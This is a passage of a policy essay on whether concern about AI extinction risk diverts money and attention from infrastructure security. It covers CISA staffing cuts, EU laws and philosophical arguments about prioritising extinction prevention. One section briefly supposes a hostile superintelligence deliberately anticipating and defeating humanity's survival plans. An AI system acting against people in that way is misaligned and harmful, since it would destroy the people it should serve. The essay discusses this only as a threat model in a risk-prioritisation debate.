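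The tests in the June order specifically measure cyber capability. An official who spent that month on rules for advanced models was therefore working partly on the threat of attacks on infrastructure, but VandeHei and Allen would count that time as spent on something else. Work on advanced models and work on infrastructure overlap too much for their column to show that one displaced the other.

### CISA's staff and budget

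CISA, the US government's main civilian agency for cyber defence, advises the companies that run power, water and telephone networks. If catastrophe planning were taking attention and money from infrastructure work in the United States, one would expect to see the effect at CISA, and the agency has shrunk a great deal.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in March 2026 that the number had fallen further. Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) gives Representative James Walkinshaw's count of roughly 2,200 by November. Walkinshaw, a Democrat, had asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, for the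 current figure at a hearing and not received one. Mullin said that the agency had "not missed a mission", although he had told Congress in June that it needed 2,800 people.

By then, CISA had fewer staff than even the administration's budget requests had proposed. The request for the 2026 fiscal year would have cut the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The 2027 request would cut 867 positions and $386 million, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. Other accounts put the budget cut at about $700 million, probably because they use a different baseline.

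The division that works most closely with outside organisations would lose 120 of its 145 positions. CISA argues in its budget justification that this would strengthen infrastructure security by focusing the agency on coordinating between sectors. Senator Elissa Slotkin objected that the cuts would hit the programmes that warn utilities and states. She noted that in July CISA had identified a threat to water systems and sent people to brief those affected. Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, replied that more money does not necessarily mean more security and that he would first look for gaps, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

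None of the reasons given for the cuts concerns AI catastrophe. The White House accused CISA of taking part in censorship and said the cuts would remove duplicated programmes and return the agency to its core mission, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The 2025 departures were also part of a general drive to shrink the federal government.

The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the obvious alternative explanation does not involve extinction either. Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, traces the hostility toward CISA to 2020, when Trump dismissed the agency's first director for rejecting claims that the presidential election had been stolen.

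Immigration enforcement, a different political priority from catastrophe planning, did draw resources away from CISA. In early 2026, a dispute in Congress over funding for immigration enforcement shut down the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, and staff numbers fell during the shutdown. The department also reportedly moved some CISA employees to immigration enforcement.

The timing also counts against the distraction argument. Nearly 1,000 people left CISA in the first half of 2025, while the federal government was moving away from AI safety. Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. If concern about catastrophe had been taking resources from CISA, the agency should have done comparatively well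 that spring.

Catastrophe planning and infrastructure security do overlap at one agency, CISA. Bhakta reports that its duties now include building the classified system for deciding which AI models need government scrutiny. CISA has lost a third of its workforce, and the specialists who can do this work may be the same ones who could otherwise help utilities secure their networks. The task came about a year after most of the departures, so it cannot have caused them, but it could slow the agency's recovery. The size of the effect depends on how many specialists the testing needs.

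Better evidence may come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In August, five House Democrats asked it to examine how the cuts had changed CISA's programmes and what effects infrastructure operators had noticed. So far, the evidence of lost work is mostly testimony. Bhakta reports that the departures included members of the agency's red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses. A former senior official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people "we are undoubtedly doing less".

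CISA was hiring again by autumn. On 25 November the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people to important posts, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months and had received a waiver from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House did not give a new staff total. If Walkinshaw's figure of 2,200 already includes the 200 recruits, another 400 would bring CISA to about 2,600, still fewer than Mullin said it needed. CISA has also launched CI Fortify, a programme to help operators keep essential services running through major disruptions.

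The outages of November 2026 probably hastened the rebuilding but did not start it, since Mullin had announced in June that he wanted about 600 recruits. It began in a year when executives and officials were growing more alarmed about advanced AI, the opposite of what we would expect if that alarm drew attention and money away from infrastructure. The alarm may even have helped, since the White House presented the hiring as part of a wider effort to protect infrastructure from hackers.

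The CISA case also weakens the third premise in its general form. Throughout 2025 and 2026, members of Congress held hearings and wrote letters about cyberattacks, and the agency kept publishing warnings. Attention to the threat was high while the staff available to deal with it fell by a third. A loss of attention is therefore not needed to explain a collapse in the work.

### Three European laws

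In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI models. Two other laws regulate the organisations that provide essential services. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive replaced the 2008 law on protecting infrastructure, and NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity.

| | AI Act: models with systemic risk in the Act's sense | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Organisations that a member state designates as critical | Medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, and some smaller ones |
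| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against intruders | Assess all kinds of hazard, protect sites, plan for alternative supplies and recovery | Manage cyber risks, keep backups, check suppliers' security |
| Supervisor | European Commission, through its AI Office | National authorities | National authorities |
| Where incident reports go | The AI Office, without undue delay | The national authority, with a first notice within 24 hours | The national authority or response team, with an early warning within 24 hours |

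An AI developer and a water company answer to different authorities. The European Commission pays for the AI Office, while member states pay for the authorities that supervise infrastructure, so closing the AI Office would not give a national water regulator another inspector. The main overlap in staff is inside the Commission, where the department DG CONNECT contains both the AI Office and the officials who deal with NIS2. Both could also try to recruit the same security specialists.

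The order in which the EU passed its laws does not suggest that catastrophe planning displaced work on infrastructure. The EU adopted its two infrastructure directives, NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, in December 2022, five months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It adopted the AI Act in 2024. But most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directives into national law, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 countries over NIS2 and 24 over the other directive.

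The delay in infrastructure work is weak evidence of crowding out, even though it came after talk of catastrophe had grown. National ministries and parliaments were responsible for the delay, while the Commission was responsible for supervising advanced models, and EU countries are often late with directives on every subject. Stronger evidence would be a ministry that set NIS2 aside to work on the AI Act.

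The regimes are less coordinated on incidents than they could be. If a general-purpose model, acting through a company's software, disabled a regional power network for several days, the operator would report the outage under NIS2 and, if its government had designated it as critical, under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The model's developer might also have to report to the AI Office, because the AI Act counts a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a "serious incident".

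The two directives require their national authorities to exchange information with each other, but neither mentions the AI Office, which did not exist when the EU adopted them. The engineers who understand the outage and the officials who understand the model could therefore each know only part of what happened. This is a problem of coordination between the two fields rather than competition, and a rule requiring the AI Office and national authorities to share reports of such incidents would reduce it with little extra work for either.

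### What catastrophe-minded funders pay for

Some funders that worry about catastrophic risk from AI also pay for resilience. The largest promise came in October 2025 from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It committed $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience. The foundation compared the work on AI resilience to building the cybersecurity industry that protects power grids, hospitals and banks. In its announcement, it did not divide the money between the two purposes or set aside a share for utilities.

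The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with about 100 staff, investigates potentially catastrophic risks from AI, according to ThreatBeat's *cyber briefing may 26 2026* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article. The institute tests whether models will help make chemical and biological weapons and whether they will plan and carry out cyberattacks, so part of its catastrophe work already concerns threats to infrastructure. In 2024 it also announced £8.5 million in grants for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, including in health care and energy, with up to £200,000 per project in the first round.

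Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, funds AI safety research. Its support for physical preparedness goes mainly to pandemic measures, such as protective equipment and ways of cleaning indoor air.

Little of this money goes directly to infrastructure operators. The British grants pay researchers, so a hospital or a power company benefits only if it later uses their findings. The sums are also small beside public budgets. The £8.5 million is less than a thirtieth of the $386 million that the Trump administration wants to cut from CISA's budget in a single year. Closing every foundation's AI programme would change little for water companies, which pay for equipment mainly out of customers' bills.

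Some donors who chose AI might otherwise have chosen infrastructure. But infrastructure was not a well-supported charitable cause before the extinction warnings either. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in resilience comes from its concern with AI, and without that concern, the money for resilience would more likely go to health research than to substations.

### Emergency managers and AI developers

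Some critics complain about who takes part in AI safety discussions but say little about how much money those discussions attract. In *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening*, a June 2026 opinion piece in CleanTechnica, Jennifer Sensiba argues that investors, software developers and people predicting a digital apocalypse dominate the debate, while emergency managers are usually missing when technology executives meet to talk about safety.

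She argues that AI companies put nearly all their effort into prevention, trying to build a model that never makes a catastrophic mistake. She compares this to building a levee without an evacuation plan. Emergency managers plan for mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery because they assume that some levees will fail. She wants AI companies, utilities and governments to adopt something like the Incident Command System, which US responders use so that agencies with different radios and ranks know who is in charge. Then, if an AI system helping to run a regional grid failed, engineers at the AI company and the utility would already have rehearsed together.

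Sensiba offers no attendance lists or survey to show that emergency managers are absent, and she writes as an informed outsider who did not finish her degree in the subject. Her practical point is still sound. When the Texas grid began to fail during the 2021 freeze, operators had minutes to cut off some customers or risk a total blackout, which is too little time to work out a chain of command.

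Developers and operators began to organise together in 2026. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose founders include JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, launched in May to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). From July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, worked to turn it into a wider forum on the risks of AI. He approached more than 40 companies in finance, energy, water, telecommunications, airlines and railways, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. In September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced the expansion as a way to strengthen the country's physical and cyber resilience.

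Dimon telephoned water and railway companies partly because he feared what an advanced model could do, which is a small piece of evidence against crowding out. Dinheiro Vivo quotes him as saying in July that Anthropic's model Mythos amounted to giving ballistic missiles to individuals. By November, according to 72news.ru (2026), which relays the Axios column, hopes rested on Dimon's alliance and on an attempt by Jay Clayton, the head of the White House task force, to unite the AI companies.

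On 1 December, a panel in Washington on AI and catastrophic risk included people from OpenAI, the network operator Comcast, the AI company Reflection AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group. They discussed superintelligence and attacks on infrastructure in the same session, and called for AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*). Nobody on the panel represented an emergency service. Gold Eagle likewise brings together developers, operators and federal agencies, but not the county officials Sensiba has in mind. So her complaint is still partly justified, although fewer people are left out now than when she wrote.

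Others want a single programme of work. George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, proposes one in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He would train volunteers in first aid and rescue, stock local supplies of fuel and medicine, give essential services several layers of backup, and restrict the most dangerous AI tools to vetted users. He thinks developing superintelligence may be a road "better left untraveled", but most of his essay is about generators, hospitals and manual procedures. He notes that a cyberattack could strike many regions at once, so towns could not count on help from their neighbours as they do after a hurricane.

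Governments also asked households to prepare. By the end of October 2026, about thirty countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, had published guidance for emergencies ranging from severe weather and cyberattacks to war, according to a New York Sun report quoted by the conservative site PJ Media. The British government suggested that households keep nine litres of bottled water and three days of food. Most of these emergencies are not caused by AI, and households bear the cost, so the guidance takes almost nothing from work on advanced models. Many governments paid attention to ordinary disasters in 2026, although a government preoccupied with extinction might have neglected this sort of measure.

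### Plain neglect

Much of the weakness in infrastructure is older than the debate about extinction risk from AI. According to 72news.ru, the Chinese state-backed hacking group Volt Typhoon has been inside American water, energy, transport and communications networks for more than five years, which would mean the intrusions began by 2021, when few politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI. Governments and companies still rely mainly on computer systems that were built before modern AI and are full of security flaws, according to Najafi's summary.

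Many public bodies and firms leave such systems in place because they cannot afford to protect them. Others will not spend millions to prevent a loss that may never come unless they are sure that an attack is near. At a December event covered in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, described the outages of 2026 as "the consequences of deferred investment in security". She said that politicians like voters to see what they have paid for, and nobody can hold a ribbon-cutting for a software licence. She also said that the incoming Democratic majority would try to reverse some of the cuts.

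Her explanation would hold even if nobody had ever warned about superintelligence. It also predicts that members of Congress would feel pressure to respond to the outages, as they did after passengers had spent a weekend sleeping in airports. The visible failure made security politically rewarding for a while, without Congress first having to stop talking about catastrophic AI.

A 2026 survey of US federal agencies by MeriTalk and Billington CyberSecurity also suggests that more attention to infrastructure would do little good without the money and staff to act on it. Of the respondents, 83 per cent said that their organisations understood their cyber risks better than they could act on them. Asked what stood in the way of greater resilience, 51 per cent named competing investment priorities or tight budgets, 48 per cent old systems and 45 per cent a shortage of specialists. Two companies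 that sell security services paid for the survey, and the competing priorities could in principle include AI safety.

The resource that catastrophe planning could most plausibly take from infrastructure is specialist staff, who are scarce. VandeHei and Allen's interviewees worried about how few people in government understand AI, and according to Najafi's summary, large companies can outbid others for the best security staff. Testing an advanced model for cyber capability and checking a utility's defences require some of the same skills, and a larger budget does not immediately increase the number of experienced people. In September, about 250 of CISA's prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance.

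## Whether preventing extinction must come first

An agency with too few security specialists has to decide whether to have them test an advanced AI model or help a water company. To choose well, it needs some view of which work is worth more. The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms also depends on such a view, because its last premise is that the lost work was worth more than whatever the warnings achieved. Some people who worry about extinction think the opposite, and a few think no other work is nearly as valuable as preventing it.

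### Krueger's claim

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argues that reducing the risk of extinction should be "an overriding priority" because all other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" (Krueger, 2026). He was replying to a study of human resilience, which in January 2026 asked him and more than 200 others how people should prepare for AI. He wrote that the questions seemed to assume that humans would still exist. Krueger runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. He also spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to an interview by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*

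His essay is only a few paragraphs long and leaves some steps unstated. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Unless governments change course, AI systems will surpass people at everything in about five years, and human extinction is then more likely than not.
2. If humanity goes extinct, all other work on resilience will have been pointless.
3. Only an international ban on developing more powerful AI can bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
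4. The ban should therefore take priority over all other work on resilience.

The claim that other work would be pointless is false if taken literally. A hospital generator that runs through a blackout in 2028 saves patients that year, even if humanity goes extinct in 2035. Medicine is likewise worthwhile even though every patient eventually dies. The claim is more plausible for projects whose benefits come late, such as a reservoir that opens in 2040. Even then, Krueger's own estimate leaves a substantial chance that humanity survives and needs the water.

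His conclusion also affects infrastructure budgets less than it seems to. A ban would need treaties, inspectors and much of ministers' time, but little of the money that pays for pumps and substations. A government could negotiate a ban and replace its water companies' controllers in the same year. The ranking matters more for someone who shares Krueger's fear but doubts governments will agree to a ban, and who would spend money on AI safety research instead.

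### Bostrom's arithmetic

Nick Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first does not require extinction to be likely or near. It depends on how many people could live in the future. In a passage that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes, Bostrom estimates that an existential catastrophe would cost more than 10<sup>16</sup> lives, or ten million billion. He calls this conservative, since it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million, would then be worth

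10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives,

or 100 million. Hardly any plan for a power grid could save that many people, so on this arithmetic an almost imperceptible reduction in extinction risk is worth more than any of them.

Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He wrote that for utilitarians who count all future lives equally and are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

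The argument depends on the premise that it is an enormous loss if future people never exist, which many people reject. It also depends on someone knowing that a project reduces the risk by one chance in 100 million rather than increasing it by as much. No experiment could detect a change that small, and a research grant that slightly speeds up a dangerous technology could easily increase the risk by more than that. Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, including Bostrom's, are inflated.

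*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects to Maxipok while accepting that the long-term future matters most. It gives the example of a world threatened by terrorists with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make every future year 5 per cent less valuable, by reducing diversity and locking in authoritarian control. Set the value of a surviving world without that government at 1. The world government then changes expected value by

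(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, the world government is the better choice, even though the gain from a safer world is 0.01 and the loss from a worse one is 0.05. The rule works only if likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom has defended it by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually become close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is implausible for some civilisations, for example one under a permanent dictator, who could refuse to learn what is morally right, or learn it and not care.

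This objection is of little help to water companies, because it favours improving the values, institutions and distribution of power that may become permanent this century, and a spare transformer does not obviously improve any of them. But it does show that even someone who cares mainly about the distant future can reasonably put some things ahead of reducing extinction risk.

### Whether uncertain harms should wait

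Other writers think that preventing extinction from AI should be a low global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which the AI education group fast.ai published the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. Its examples are the pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change, all of which had already begun or were imminent. It also argues that the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

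Most signatories did not ask for that, which is some evidence that they thought the danger was further off. But Krueger demanded a ban, which is close to what a sincere believer would do according to the essay. The essay also leaves out how long prevention takes, and a danger ten years away is already urgent if preventing it takes ten years.

Nature's 2023 editorial against doomsday talk made a similar case. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the editorial had missed a basic rule of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse.

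Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the seals on the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI, which might kill eight billion people, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be extremely confident, and he doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that confident.

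A rule like this could forbid almost anything if someone describes a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection in general but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, for instance, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. It is less clear how reliable such answers are, since researchers' forecasts in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

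Price's rule is a persuasive reason not to ignore extinction, but it doesn't determine the order of priorities. Someone can set a low bar for taking a risk seriously and still spend more on something else. The rule also applies to the collapse of a national power grid, which would be disastrous too. Price wants people to work on both short-term and long-term risks. He thinks limited time and money make cooperation more important, because separate camps of specialists would use them less efficiently.

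### Absolute priority and greater weight

Saying that preventing extinction "comes first" can mean that it has absolute priority, so that no amount of any other good can compensate for a higher risk of extinction. It can also mean that preventing extinction is worth more than preventing most other harms but can still be weighed against them. The two views would lead to very different budgets.

A foundation might give grants of $10 million each, which its trustees score in points, giving extinction as much weight as they think right. The best projects get funded first, so the first grant for AI safety is worth 50 points and the next four are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10. A grant for backup power in hospitals is worth 25. Trustees who give extinction greater weight choose whichever next grant is worth more, so they fund AI safety three times and then the hospitals. Trustees who give it absolute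 priority fund the hospitals only when nothing further could reduce the risk of extinction at all, so they keep funding AI safety even when the next grant would achieve almost nothing.

Giving absolute priority to preventing extinction would end public spending on infrastructure, except where the infrastructure itself reduced the risk of extinction, because a government could always spend more on prevention. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* lists extremely expensive measures that a government could adopt, such as paying researchers large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or building more and more underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

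Krueger's word "overriding" suggests absolute priority. Bostrom's arithmetic only gives extinction greater weight, but the weight is so large that the result is nearly the same in practice. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than any other disaster can still put money into protecting water and power systems if they also think the ten-thousandth AI safety grant would achieve less than the first.

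### Three barriers to extinction

How much the next unit of money achieves depends partly on where it goes. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the route to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, it has to become global, and it has to kill everyone or prevent recovery. If c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g the probability that it becomes global once it has started, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, the probability of extinction is

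p = c × g × e.

If c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 10 per cent, then p is 1 per cent, and halving any one of the three reduces p to 0.5 per cent. The effect on p depends on the proportional change in each factor. Cutting c by ten percentage points, from 20 to 10 per cent, halves the risk of extinction, while cutting g by ten points, from 50 to 40 per cent, reduces it by only a fifth.

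Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend on all three stages if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements at each stage run out. The exception is a stage where the probability is close to 100 per cent, which is often very hard to halve. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

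They call the last stage "resilience", meaning the survival of the species, for example through shelters or isolated communities with stored food. Resilient power and water systems would mostly help at an earlier stage, by stopping a local disaster from becoming global. Some of their advice for that earlier stage, such as not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, could also appear in a utility's manual.

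The best answer for someone who agrees with Krueger is that a superintelligent system would be unlike an asteroid or a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a category called agency risk, in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. They mention machine intelligence as a possible case, and note that such an adversary could anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. The last factor would then stay close to one no matter how many shelters people built.

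If g and e are both 95 per cent and c is 20 per cent, the risk of extinction is about 18 per cent. Reducing e to 90 per cent might take an enormous effort and would lower the risk only to about 17 per cent, whereas halving c would lower it to about 9 per cent. In that case, nearly all the money for that danger should go into preventing it.

This is a good argument for putting prevention first against a hostile superintelligence, if such a system would be as capable as the argument assumes. What resilient infrastructure could achieve after a loss of control is a separate question. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a scenario of rapid AI progress. It argues that defensive technology should protect potential victims more and hunt down attackers less. In online comments on the response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent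 advocate of Krueger's sort of pessimism, doubts that defences will keep up. He asks why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. His example shows that people neglect to build defences in time, which is also a reason to fund more of them.

The rejoinder also applies to only one danger. When criminals use AI to attack a power company, all three factors may be well below one, and work at every stage is worthwhile. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their analysis does not settle how to divide money between risks.

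### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley do not rely on Bostrom's premise about future people. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter, because a catastrophe would kill so many people alive now. They apply the test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution, which puts a money value on small reductions in the risk of death.

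Their calculation covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The steps are as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
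2. Across 330 million people, that is an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, brings the value down to $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the cost, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a standard value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

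The weak point is the 0.1 percentage points, which is their estimate and not a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the package is no longer worth its cost if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance also get very little of the money, at most $10 billion, while most of the rest goes to work against pandemics. The result for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI spending passes the test by itself, although they think it is among the most effective parts.

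"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" recommends that governments fund every catastrophe-prevention measure that passes a cost-benefit test, and that people who care about the distant future ask for no more than that. A government that put the distant future above everything else would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for small reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. The extra spending would also add little safety, because the best measures would already be funded and less risk would remain for each new one to remove. The paper would also fund underground refuges, which do little for people alive today, up to the amount citizens are willing to give for the sake of future people. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

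Under this approach, extinction gets a large share of attention without a special rule, because so many living people would die. The same test would justify buying spare transformers for a power grid if they prevented more damage than they cost.

### Two programmes and one budget

Whether the two kinds of spending compete then depends on how a government sets its budget. Consider a hypothetical government with two proposals, each of which costs $10 billion now:

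- The infrastructure programme replaces old industrial controllers and buys spare transformers. The work takes five years and then prevents $3 billion of damage a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, this is worth about $23 billion today.
- The AI safety programme reduces the chance of a global catastrophe at the end of the decade by 0.005 percentage points. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, this is worth about $32 billion.

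Both pass the test. If the government has exactly $10 billion, it funds the AI safety programme and leaves the controllers as they are. If it funds everything that passes, it spends $20 billion, gains about $55 billion and does not have to rank the two.

Now suppose the AI safety programme is only half as effective and reduces the risk by 0.0025 percentage points. It would then be worth about $16 billion, which is still more than it costs but less than the infrastructure programme is worth. With a fixed budget, the government should reverse its decision because of a difference in risk reduction that nobody could measure. If it instead funds every programme that is worth more than it costs, its decision does not change.

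No government funds every worthwhile project, and some resources, such as experienced security specialists, are fixed for years whatever the budget. But when one of these two programmes needs more money, it should come from whatever achieves least in the whole budget, which might be a road that few people use, and not necessarily from the other programme. A finance ministry would make the two compete unnecessarily if it put them into a single fund for "AI risks".

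### How soon advanced AI arrives

In January 2026, Krueger forecast that AI would surpass people across the board around 2031. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Shulman and Thornley's view of the timing is closer to that survey than to Toby Ord's even chance of human-level AI by 2120. The survey is old, and forecasters at the time often expected progress to be slower than it was. On two of four AI benchmarks, results in June 2022 fell outside the range to which forecasters had given 90 per cent odds ten months earlier.

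The hypothetical programmes show how much these dates matter. Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century is roughly 1 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose that the AI safety programme removes one two-hundredth of the risk, whenever the danger comes, and that a catastrophe would end all the benefits of the infrastructure programme. In billions of dollars at today's value, the results are:

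| When the danger comes | Chance of catastrophe | Infrastructure programme | AI safety programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 50 per cent | 11 | about 2,300 |
| 2031 | 1 per cent | 22 | 45 |
| 2036 | 1 per cent | 23 | 32 |
| 2059 | 1 per cent | 23 | 7 |

If the danger comes in 2059, the infrastructure programme delivers all 20 years of its benefits first, while the AI safety programme no longer justifies its cost. The result for AI safety depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 per cent, the AI safety programme is worth about $24 billion and justifies its cost, though the infrastructure programme is still worth more, at about $39 billion.

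The value of the AI safety programme depends more on how likely catastrophe is than on when it might come. Moving a 1 per cent danger from 2036 to 2031 raises the value from $32 billion to $45 billion, but a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is slightly more optimistic than Krueger's view, raises it into the trillions. People who argue about whether AI will surpass humans in five years or thirty may therefore be arguing about the less important number. The figure in the trillions also assumes that research can still remove one two-hundredth of the risk in under five years, which is doubtful if the research takes as long to get going as new transformers do.

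Even in that worst case, the infrastructure programme is worth slightly more than its cost, and it would do much better if it worked sooner. If the same $10 billion paid for stored fuel, staff training and practice in running the network by hand, and prevented $3 billion of damage every year from the start, it would save about $12 billion at today's value by 2031, repaying its cost before the danger came, even if nobody survived. Someone who expects advanced AI very soon has good reason to prefer infrastructure work that takes effect quickly, but not to abandon such work.

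Nobody has to commit to a single date either. Severin Field, who has written with Krueger about experts' disagreements over AI risk and took part in the same study, also wants people to take the worst outcomes seriously. But in *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI-augmented minds* (2026), he advises keeping wide margins of error and building the capacity to adapt.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

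A government might also pay for resilience for reasons unrelated to how bad extinction would be. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries better able to withstand AI accidents will gain more from AI than their rivals. He describes five contests between countries: developing human-level AI, using AI across the economy, dominating the world market for it, using it for military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.

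Jackson expects accidents to be a permanent feature of these contests. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how their failures will combine. The first country to develop advanced AI begins a long period in which it both gains benefits and suffers damage, and the difference between the two is what matters. Jackson describes four futures between great abundance and extinction, ranging from occasional small accidents to damage that far exceeds the benefits.

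In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but has accident costs 5 per cent lower eventually overtakes the leader. To take invented figures, if AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader's accidents cost 90, the leader gains 10 a year. The runner-up's accidents cost 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. If it starts five years late, it catches up about 16 years after the leader started. If the leader's accidents cost 102 instead, the leader loses 2 a year. The runner-up's accidents then cost 96.9, so it still gains 3.1 a year.

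The advantage is much smaller when accidents cost little. If they cost the leader only 10 a year, the same 5 per cent saving would take about 900 years to make up for a five-year delay. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in mild futures. His illustration assumes that both countries get the same benefits from AI and that their costs never change. However, a leader might use its head start to become permanently richer or learn to prevent its own accidents.

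Jackson deliberately leaves extinction out of his four futures, so he does not answer Krueger. His argument may still persuade officials who find talk of extinction far-fetched. He notes that the United States and China both mention AI risk in their national strategies, but neither treats the ability to manage it as a source of advantage. A finance minister who accepted his reasoning would pay for barriers that keep failures from spreading between computer networks, and for faster recovery from outages, as part of economic policy, with money that was never available for AI safety research.

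## Whether infrastructure failures can lead to an existential catastrophe

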